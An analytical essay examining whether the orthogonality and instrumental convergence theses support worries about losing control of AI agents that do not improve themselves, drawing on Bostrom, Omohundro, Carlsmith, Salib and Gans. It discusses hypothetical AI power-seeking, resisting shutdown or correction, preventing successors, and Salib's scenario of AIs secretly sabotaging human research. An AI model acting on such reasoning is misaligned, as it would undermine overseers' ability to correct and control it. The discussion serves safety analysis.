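# Do orthogonality and instrumental convergence support concern about losing control of AI agents that do not improve themselves?

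## The two theses and the part self-improvement played

The orthogonality thesis is roughly that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is roughly that agents with very different goals still have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as money or their own survival. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both theses the wording that later writers quote. Together, the theses support a well-known worry that an AI with a goal nobody intended might grab resources and resist shutdown.

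In the classic form of that worry, the AI also improves itself. It redesigns its own software, gets better at redesigning it, and soon becomes more capable than any human. AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, don't have to do this. Whether the theses still matter for agents that don't improve themselves depends on what self-improvement added to the argument.

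### Final goals, instrumental goals and orthogonality

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its final goals. Bostrom gives tax returns as an example. A cellist and a rock climber may have no ambitions in common, yet both file their taxes without any urge to do so, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their music or climbing. Similarly, an AI could have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death, because it can't finish its work while it is off.

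The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom states it, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could be very skilled at these and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

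He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself. The second exception doesn't apply to agents that don't modify themselves, so the thesis is, if anything, slightly easier to defend for them. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and doesn't show which goals real systems will have or how hard it would be to give a system the goal its designers want.

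### Instrumental convergence and the list of goals

Bostrom's second thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, illustrates the idea with an AI that wants only to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. This thesis also has exceptions, since an agent whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money.

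The list of such goals is older than the name. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His systems try to:

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals, and act more and more like the rational agent of economic theory;
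- protect those goals from modification, and protect their way of measuring success from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro puts self-improvement first because his argument builds on it. In a talk posted online by Self-Aware Systems (2009), where he worked, he claims that AI systems will want to improve themselves and then asks what self-improving systems will want. An AI might begin with conflicting aims, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and form them into a single consistent ranking as it redesigns itself. If consistency comes about this way, an agent that never redesigns itself might keep its conflicting aims, so there is less reason to predict that it will protect its goals as a perfectly rational agent would.

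Bostrom's argument is shorter. He assumes an agent that already has a final goal and reasons well about how to achieve it, and he considers what would help it do so. He identifies five instrumental goals and sets limits on each, which people can easily leave out when they retell the argument.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working toward its goal | Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy |
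| Goal preservation ("goal-content integrity") | An agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to achieve it | An agent may change its goals to win a partner's trust, or because a rarely relevant goal costs too much to store |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | It costs time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | Obtaining and learning the technology can cost more than it returns |
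| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | Agents without cheap ways to gather or use resources, or with equally powerful rivals, may find it a poor investment |

Bostrom says he is mainly describing a superintelligence, an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. His most dramatic conclusion, that a huge range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. In the classic argument, recursive self-improvement produces that agent.

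### The intelligence explosion

In recursive self-improvement, an AI makes itself or its successor more capable, and the added capability speeds the next improvement. The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good favored building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

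In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. He uses "soon" cautiously, to mean within decades.

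Each step of Chalmers's argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. An agent that could improve itself but doesn't want to, or whose operators prevent it, is subject to a defeater. So Chalmers allowed for capable agents that don't improve themselves, though he did not build his argument around them.

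Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a simple model of how fast the process might go. In this model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, writes the model in a way that shows exactly where self-improvement enters:

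dI/dt = (αI + β) / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, R is recalcitrance, β is the effort of outsiders, such as a team of researchers, and αI is the system's own effort, which rises with its intelligence. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If α is also zero, so that only the outsiders work on the system, intelligence grows linearly.

Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in this case doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if the researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system starts by contributing as much effort as they do. Without the system's contribution, but with everything else unchanged, including the falling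 recalcitrance, intelligence only doubles by month 18, and a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years. That is still quick by most standards, but people would have time to notice.

The model depends on its assumptions about recalcitrance, which both critics dispute. To support falling recalcitrance, Bostrom cited Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced the gains. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and ever more money and labor made up the difference. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles toward a steady rate and no explosion occurs. He adds that an agent can make its predictions somewhat faster and more accurate by editing its own code, but only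 up to hard limits. Past those, it needs better hardware or better data from the outside world.

These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AI will become very capable. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The growth models don't address how far beyond current knowledge an AI would have to go to be dangerous.

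### What self-improvement did for the argument

In the classic argument, an AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. The orthogonality thesis implies that its intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that, whatever its goals are, it has reason to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. Without strong countermeasures, the result is catastrophe.

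Neither thesis implies that an AI has any particular ability. An agent may have every reason to take over a power grid and no idea how to do it. Arguments that relied on an intelligence explosion assumed the agent would have the ability. In his 2014 book, Bostrom credits a superintelligence with what he calls cognitive superpowers, which Benthall lists as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Someone who assumes an agent has all six hardly needs to explain in detail how it would take control.

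The explosion would also leave people no time to react. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was much more likely than a slower one. If it took days or less, people could not study an early failure and fix the next version, because by then they would no longer control any next version.

Speed also mattered because if one project's system goes from ordinary to overwhelming in a week, competing projects have no time to catch up. Bostrom calls the resulting lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination. It leads to what he calls a singleton, a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the global level. Thorstad points out, and Bostrom acknowledged, that a slower rise gives other projects more time to compete for power and gives humanity more time to learn about the systems and respond. Anyone who expects one AI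 to end up in charge without a fast takeoff therefore has to explain why no other AI would have comparable power.

Finally, self-improvement was itself on the list of convergent instrumental goals. On this argument, developers would not have to give an AI the goal of becoming superintelligent, because an AI with the goal of calculating pi would see that greater intelligence would help and try to acquire it. Bostrom's 2012 paper makes a narrower claim, that an agent will place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Whether a capable agent would choose to improve itself is a separate question.

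Without self-improvement, the two theses still imply that agents would have reasons to want survival and resources, but the argument needs another explanation for their ability, speed and dominance, or has to work without those traits. Such an argument is possible in principle. Bales and colleagues treat the danger of power-seeking AI and the prospect of an intelligence explosion as two arguments, with the explosion as one reason among several to expect systems capable enough to be dangerous. Thorstad commends attempts to make the case without an explosion, but he thinks they need more support, above all to show that less extraordinary agents could cause an existential catastrophe rather than an ordinary disaster.

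### Agents that do not improve themselves

A non-self-improving agent is an AI agent that does not make itself or a successor more capable on its own initiative. People may still improve or replace it.

An agent improves itself when it decides to change its own code or training, or to build a better successor, and does so. Omohundro and Bostrom had this kind of self-improvement in mind, and the definition excludes it.

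If a laboratory's staff train a new version of an agent, the agent may be far more capable next year and still count as non-self-improving. In Benthall's equation this is growth through β, and nothing in the definition keeps β small. A harder case is a laboratory that assigns an AI to write code for the next model. Because the AI was given this job, it has not improved a successor on its own initiative, but the laboratory's progress may still speed up. The term "non-self-improving" describes how an agent behaves and does not imply that AI in general will advance slowly.

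An agent learns within a task when it reads an error message and tries something else, or finds a password in a file and uses it. It then knows more and can do more in that setting, but its underlying abilities are the same. Bostrom discusses gathering information under the same heading as cognitive enhancement, which makes the distinction between the two slightly less clear. In this report, an agent can gather any amount of information and still count as non-self-improving.

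### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In other words, people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the systems. The definition doesn't mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't require a single dominant AI.

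According to the same report, loss of control would require AI systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. The two theses bear mostly on propensity. The report's assessment as of February 2026 was that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

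*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of loss of control specifically for catastrophic and existential risks, but notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to call a loss of control catastrophic only when the harm is global and lasting.

People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could have this effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. People could cede control to systems that have no goals, so that danger doesn't depend on either thesis. The theses matter where an agent works against the people trying to correct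 it, and anyone making an argument about such an agent has to explain where its power comes from.

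## The argument restated without self-improvement

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis could both be true in a world where no AI ever causes a disaster. Suppose every AI agent people build has the goals its designers wanted. Agents with terrible goals would still be possible, which is all that the orthogonality thesis requires. Suppose also that money and computing power would help all these agents, but each asks for permission before acquiring any. Power would then be useful for a wide range of goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis says, and people would still be in control.

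Bostrom's wording of instrumental convergence includes a prediction, since he infers from the usefulness of certain instrumental goals that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calling the one about usefulness Goal Realization and the one about what agents will do Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents are likely to pursue these goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent that wants only a little more money or computing time could still fit Goal Pursuit.

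Both theses also concern possible goals in general, whereas the goals of real systems will depend on what developers intend and how they train the systems. Bales and colleagues, taking up a point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, note that both theses could therefore be true but irrelevant. Power might help with nearly every possible goal and still be useless for the few that developers produce.

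### The seven premises

The argument needs more premises to get from the two theses to a catastrophe without self-improvement. Each premise below assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. Agency: people will build and deploy non-self-improving agents that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, and that understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.
2. Misalignment: some of these agents will have goals that the people responsible for them did not intend and would not accept.
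3. Usefulness of power: gaining or keeping power would help some of the misaligned agents achieve their goals.
4. Dangerous pursuit: some of the agents that power would help will seek it against people's wishes, and on a scale that threatens human control.
5. Sufficient power: alone or together, these agents will be able to gain power on that scale unless people stop them.
6. Failed correction: people will not stop them in time.
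7. Catastrophe: the resulting loss of control will do global and lasting harm.

If the first four premises are true, some misaligned agents will seek enough power to threaten human control. Sufficient power implies that they will gain it unless people stop them, and Failed correction implies that people will not stop them. People will then have lost control of the agents, and if Catastrophe is also true, the harm will be global and lasting.

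The conclusion would still follow without Usefulness of power, because if misaligned agents seek dangerous amounts of power, their reasons for doing so don't affect the outcome. The list includes this premise because it is the usual reason for believing Dangerous pursuit. Another possible reason, which Bales and colleagues point out, is that people might deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power.

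### What the theses support

| Premise | Support from the two theses | What changes without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | None. Both theses take it for granted that the AI has goals | Omohundro's reason to expect a consistent set of goals no longer applies, but the premise doesn't require consistency |
| Misalignment | Orthogonality answers the objection that an intelligent agent would have decent goals. It doesn't make bad goals likely | Developers no longer have to worry that an agent will choose to build a successor with worse goals |
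| Usefulness of power | Instrumental convergence supports it directly, if the thesis covers the goals real agents have | Survival and resources are still useful, but the argument can't rely on the agent upgrading itself |
| Dangerous pursuit | Instrumental convergence supplies a motive, which other considerations may outweigh | A less capable agent is more likely to fail, so it has less reason to try |
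| Sufficient power | None | The power has to come from somewhere else |
| Failed correction | Instrumental convergence gives the agent a motive to resist correction, but not the ability | People may have more time to notice and respond |
| Catastrophe | Orthogonality weakens the hope that an AI in control would do good things with it | A single AI is less likely to end up in charge |

The step from Usefulness of power to Dangerous pursuit is easy to miss. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but during certain storms it sends electricity to only one of them. The system is misaligned and could do serious harm, yet it isn't trying to hack into more computers or stop its operators from taking it off the grid. More computing power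 might help it, but its training has steered it away from considering plans of that kind.

Carlsmith accepts that such a system is possible, and he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of the systems people build. But he doubts that such a system would be easy to train, because it would have to understand what power could do for it and consistently ignore this when making plans.

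The reasons for Agency come from engineering and economics. Carlsmith argues that planning is useful for many of the tasks people want AI to perform, that training a planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that performs them, and that planning may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler for the opposite view, that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. This dispute does not depend on whether the AI improves itself.

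Orthogonality matters again at the end of the argument, because it counts against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value what is good, so that losing control to it wouldn't be so bad. Carlsmith argues that an AI built to lose at chess won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, just because its programmers make it more intelligent. He adds that, even if Bostrom's thesis is true, intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The philosophers Müller and Cannon deny the thesis for a kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on one's own goals.

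Removing self-improvement weakens Sufficient power and Failed correction the most, because the original argument relied on an intelligence explosion for both the AI's ability and its speed. However, Sufficient power requires less than world domination by one AI, since it allows the agents to gain power together. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered even though no single person or institution rules the world.

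### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith's report contains a close counterpart to the seven premises. It is about AI systems with three properties:

- they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy;
- they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- their model lets them work out what would follow from gaining power over people, about as well as a human could.

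He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans but doesn't qualify, because its model of the world covers only the board.

His premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Carlsmith's premise | His probability (2021) | Nearest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Agency, part of Sufficient power |
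| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Agency |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Misalignment, Usefulness of power |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Dangerous pursuit |
| This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Sufficient power, Failed correction |
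| This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Catastrophe |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He estimates that the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

None of the six premises assumes self-improvement. Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas that people often confuse: very fast progress, a sharp break from past trends, one actor getting far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. For example, progress could be very fast but still follow past trends and leave nobody far ahead. He thinks these can affect the risk significantly, but that serious risks can arise without any of them. His definition of planning doesn't require a system to be able to modify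 itself, or even to keep learning after training.

He doesn't assume superintelligence either. An APS system has to outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, but it may be worse than people at others. He deliberately made this requirement low, and admits that it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. His underlying worry is about "creating agents much more intelligent than us", and he concedes in a footnote that this worry may require AI to replace more of human thinking than his definition does. The argument may therefore be less convincing for the weakest systems that meet the definition.

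Carlsmith also doesn't rule out self-improvement, so his probabilities cover futures both with and without an intelligence explosion. In explaining his 40% for disempowerment, he says it is far from certain, "especially in slower take-off scenarios", that trillion-dollar damage would grow to that scale. This suggests he would give a lower number if an intelligence explosion were ruled out, though he doesn't say how much lower.

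### What happens when the probabilities change

Multiplied together, Carlsmith's numbers give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith repeats that figure in the conclusion of a shorter version of the report for the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), this time for a catastrophe within his lifetime.

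Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the product. Suppose someone thinks that, without self-improvement, high-impact power-seeking is only half as likely to grow into the disempowerment of humanity. The 40% becomes 20%, and the product falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. If they also halve the 65% for high-impact power-seeking, the product falls to 1.3%. Someone who takes it as given that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so would instead set the first two probabilities to 100%, which raises the original 5.1% to 9.9%.

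This arithmetic keeps the other numbers fixed, but in practice they would often change together. One reason Carlsmith gives for doubting that power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage is that people will probably see smaller failures first and respond to them. Anyone who lowers the probability of disempowerment because they trust people to respond well should also lower the probability of high-impact power-seeking, and the result would then fall by more than half.

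People disagree about whether to multiply such estimates at all. Each estimate should be made as if the earlier premises were true, which is hard to imagine. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is meant to apply to a world where AI systems have already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably choose a number that is too low.

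The number of premises also affects the result. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so splitting the same argument into more steps tends to lower the product of the probabilities. If every step gets 80%, three steps give 51% and six give 26%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". A list of seven premises is slightly more prone to it than a list of six.

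Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't meet the definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith responds to these worries by arguing that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%, but this is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. When he used low-end and high-end probabilities in the six-premise version, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

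The range is so wide that the product is a weak forecast. The separate probabilities are more useful because they show where people disagree. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reports that he chose his probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate came from Shah's greater optimism about possible remedies, which is mainly a disagreement about Failed correction among the seven premises.

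### Shorter versions of the argument

Leonard Dung's 2024 argument for near-term disempowerment belongs to the same family. Thorstad calls it a related presentation of the argument from power-seeking, and he finds the same reasoning at the center of Dung's and Carlsmith's work. It has two steps:

- people will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents;
- misaligned agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

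Neither step depends on the agents improving themselves. But the second step combines two of the seven premises, Usefulness of power and Dangerous pursuit, and it leaves open whether the agents would succeed.

Dung's definitions make this second step harder to defend. According to Thorstad, Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals, values or objective correspond to the ones its designers want it to have, and as misaligned otherwise. Even a small mismatch makes a model misaligned, so it is easy to believe that people will deploy misaligned agents but harder to believe that such agents would typically disempower humanity. This is why the Misalignment premise above requires goals that the people responsible *would not accept*. Dung also defines instrumental convergence purely as a claim about usefulness, so he needs a further argument to show that agents will seek power at all, let alone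 a dangerous amount of it.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) condenses the argument into four steps: some AI systems will soon be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, some of those will seek power, and this will lead to human disempowerment and an existential catastrophe. This version starts by assuming that the systems are dangerously capable and has no separate step for people's attempts to stop them. Removing self-improvement matters most at those two points, so the longer list is better for testing the argument without it.

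### Where the singularity hypothesis comes in

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Bales and colleagues identify two ways it connects to the argument from power-seeking. An explosion could lead to power-seeking if people trying to make AI more capable set it off and end up with misaligned systems of enormous ability. It could also result from power-seeking if a misaligned agent set it off because greater ability would help the agent achieve its goals.

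The singularity hypothesis does not imply that AI systems will seek power, because an intelligence explosion might produce systems that do exactly what people want. Power-seeking does not imply an explosion either. Bales and colleagues build the power-seeking argument around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why this could lead to catastrophe, and why people would build such systems anyway. An explosion helps to answer only the second question, and there are other possible answers to it. Large numbers of AI systems might gain power by cooperating, or people might hand it over because the systems are useful. If either of these can supply enough power, the argument does not need the singularity hypothesis.

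Restricting the argument to agents that do not improve themselves rules out an intelligence explosion that an agent starts on its own. It still allows one that people start by assigning AI systems to AI research, and such an explosion would make Sufficient power easier to defend.

An intelligence explosion that the agent itself starts creates a different difficulty. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes cognitive enhancement as well as acquiring resources, so anyone who uses the list to argue that an agent would seek resources has to explain why it wouldn't also try to improve itself.

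## Whether a capable agent would improve itself

Instrumental convergence gives a capable agent a reason to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the usual conclusion: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." An agent might not improve itself because it can't, because people prevent it, or because it prefers not to. How dangerous the agent remains depends on which of these reasons applies.

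### Agents that can't, and agents that people stop

To improve a leading AI model, an agent would have to do machine learning research at or beyond the state of the art and have enough computers to train the result. Many agents will lack the skill or the hardware. Even an agent with both might gain little if Benthall is right that editing its own code helps only up to a point.

An agent doesn't need the ability to retrain itself in order to break into a computer network or deceive its operators. Being unable to improve itself also doesn't remove an agent's motive to do so. If it understands that a better version of itself would be useful but has no computers to train one, it has an extra reason to acquire computers. But as long as it can't improve itself, it can't use the power it gains to become more intelligent and then gain more power.

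An agent that people prevent from improving itself has the ability and the motive to do so, and only the barrier stops it. Its operators might keep it away from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training software and spare computers. These measures wouldn't stop it from misusing an email account. Monitoring can cover more of what an agent does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an automated monitor check every action of its research and engineering agents before it takes effect. *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an article in the Indian newspaper Mint, reports that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

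If an agent gets past the barrier and starts to improve itself, the original argument about an intelligence explosion applies to it. An argument that leaves out self-improvement therefore applies to this kind of agent only while the barrier holds.

### Salib's argument that AIs would refuse

An agent might also decline to improve itself even if it were able and free to do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would decline, because a more capable successor would threaten them just as AI threatens people. He assumes orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and adds that nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the goal they intend. These claims are equally true when the designer is an AI.

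In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the computers the paper clip AI runs on, and when the paper clip AI tries to disable it, the steel collector destroys its creator.

Even a successor with the same goal as the paper clip AI could be its rival. If the AI values only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will value only the clips the successor makes. The AI could instead train the successor on the AI's own reward signal, so that a clip made by either would count for both. But training often produces a goal that was only correlated with the reward.

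Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world, using one key for each chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key earned more reward. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, and a successor trained on the same reward might come to value casting it. By the older AI's standards, the successor would waste metal on the wrong kind of clip. The older AI couldn't copy its goal of bending metal into the successor, because that goal would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

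An agent could improve itself without retraining by running more copies of itself or moving to faster hardware. Salib replies that copies may compete with each other, and that better hardware might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. This is the least convincing part of his paper. An agent could rent computers instead of building a factory, and it could delete each copy after it finished its task.

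Whether an agent refuses to improve itself depends on which of three capabilities it has: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers every order in which an AI might acquire them.

| Order of arrival | What the agent does | Salib's initial rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
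| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

It matters whether an agent sees the risk before it can align a successor, because it would then have a reason to put off improving itself until it can.

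Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to be very good at machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. People fit this pattern. Most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

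He adds that the orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement may be less dangerous than they look. Those orders would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem, and in that case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve alignment soon too.

However, an AI can understand a risk and take it anyway. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the arguments about risk, but people can explain them too and still build more capable AI. He suggests they do this because each company or country expects its rivals to continue if it stops. AIs could face the same problem, though he thinks they may be better at cooperating. They might predict each other's choices because they are copies of the same system. They might also show each other their code, but this only helps if the other AI can interpret it, which Salib admits may be hard. There might also be only a few AIs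 capable of self-improvement at first, which would make agreement easier.

Even if the AIs agreed, people might carry on building better ones. Salib suggests that the AIs could stop this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. They would have another motive to do so, since people tend to stop running old models when better ones are available. Salib presents this sabotage as a way AIs might save humanity from building a superintelligence, but it is also a good example of loss of control, because AIs would be secretly deciding what research people could complete. Salib's reasons for an agent to refuse to improve itself could therefore also make it dangerous.

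### When an agent would accept the risk

Salib's argument fails if the agent knows that its successor will share its goals. In a footnote, he says that an AI might then gladly accept being replaced.

The agent doesn't need to be certain, either. Suppose it expects to achieve an amount *a* by itself, a larger amount *b* if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor has other goals. If the probability of shared goals is *p*, building the successor is the better bet whenever

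*pb* > *a*.

If a successor with the same goals would achieve 100 times as much, the agent should take the risk whenever the chance of getting such a successor is above 1%. If the agent expects people to replace it next month, *a* is small, so it has even less to lose. The agent might also improve its odds by making small changes and testing each one, although it could undo a bad change only if the changed version allowed this or couldn't prevent it.

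An agent that doesn't care about its own survival might still refuse to improve itself. The AI that values bent paper clips has a reason to prevent a future full of cast ones, whether or not it will still exist then. Salib's argument thus depends on the agent protecting its goals, which Bostrom lists separately from self-preservation.

The argument fails for an agent that cares only about its present task. If it only wants to finish a piece of code, it doesn't care that the code will help train a successor with different goals. It would help build the successor if asked, but it would also have little reason to seek lasting power.

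The agents most likely to refuse to improve themselves are those that care about the long run, and they also have the most reason to resist people who want to change or replace them. Salib expects serious danger even without self-improvement, possibly "on the order of nuclear war or pandemics." He mentions AIs that hack, deceive people or control weapons on their own initiative, as well as people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He also warns that people might build a superintelligence directly.

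### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. He imagines an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. Each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and holds resources *f*(*s*), and it costs an AI *c*(*y*) to reach strength *y*. Once the AI has taken the resources of everyone weaker, it has

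∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

left to spend on its goal, such as making paper clips. If every increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI will keep going until it is stronger than every human and has taken everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can only improve itself by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paper clip AI begins with no power of its own. If it switches on a power specialist, the specialist will become stronger than it and take its resources, leaving no paper clips. The paper clip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist off. It is willing to switch on research specialists because they can't seize anything, and they have the same reason not to switch on a power specialist.

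Gans's AI can therefore get better at research but still refuse to build anything that could gain power, while Salib's refuses to build any significantly improved successor that it can't align. Gans and Salib also reach different conclusions about safety. In Gans's model, AIs can get resources only through voluntary trade, so people end up no worse off.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI has to create another AI to gain power, so it doesn't cover an agent that can already hack into computers by itself. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. He also considers whether the paper clip AI could design a specialist that hands over what it seizes, but he thinks the specialist might keep accumulating power in case its owner needed more. Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable. They matter even more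 for agents that don't improve themselves, because a model in which an AI can gain power only by building another AI can't show that agents which never build one are harmless.

### How far AI builds AI in 2026

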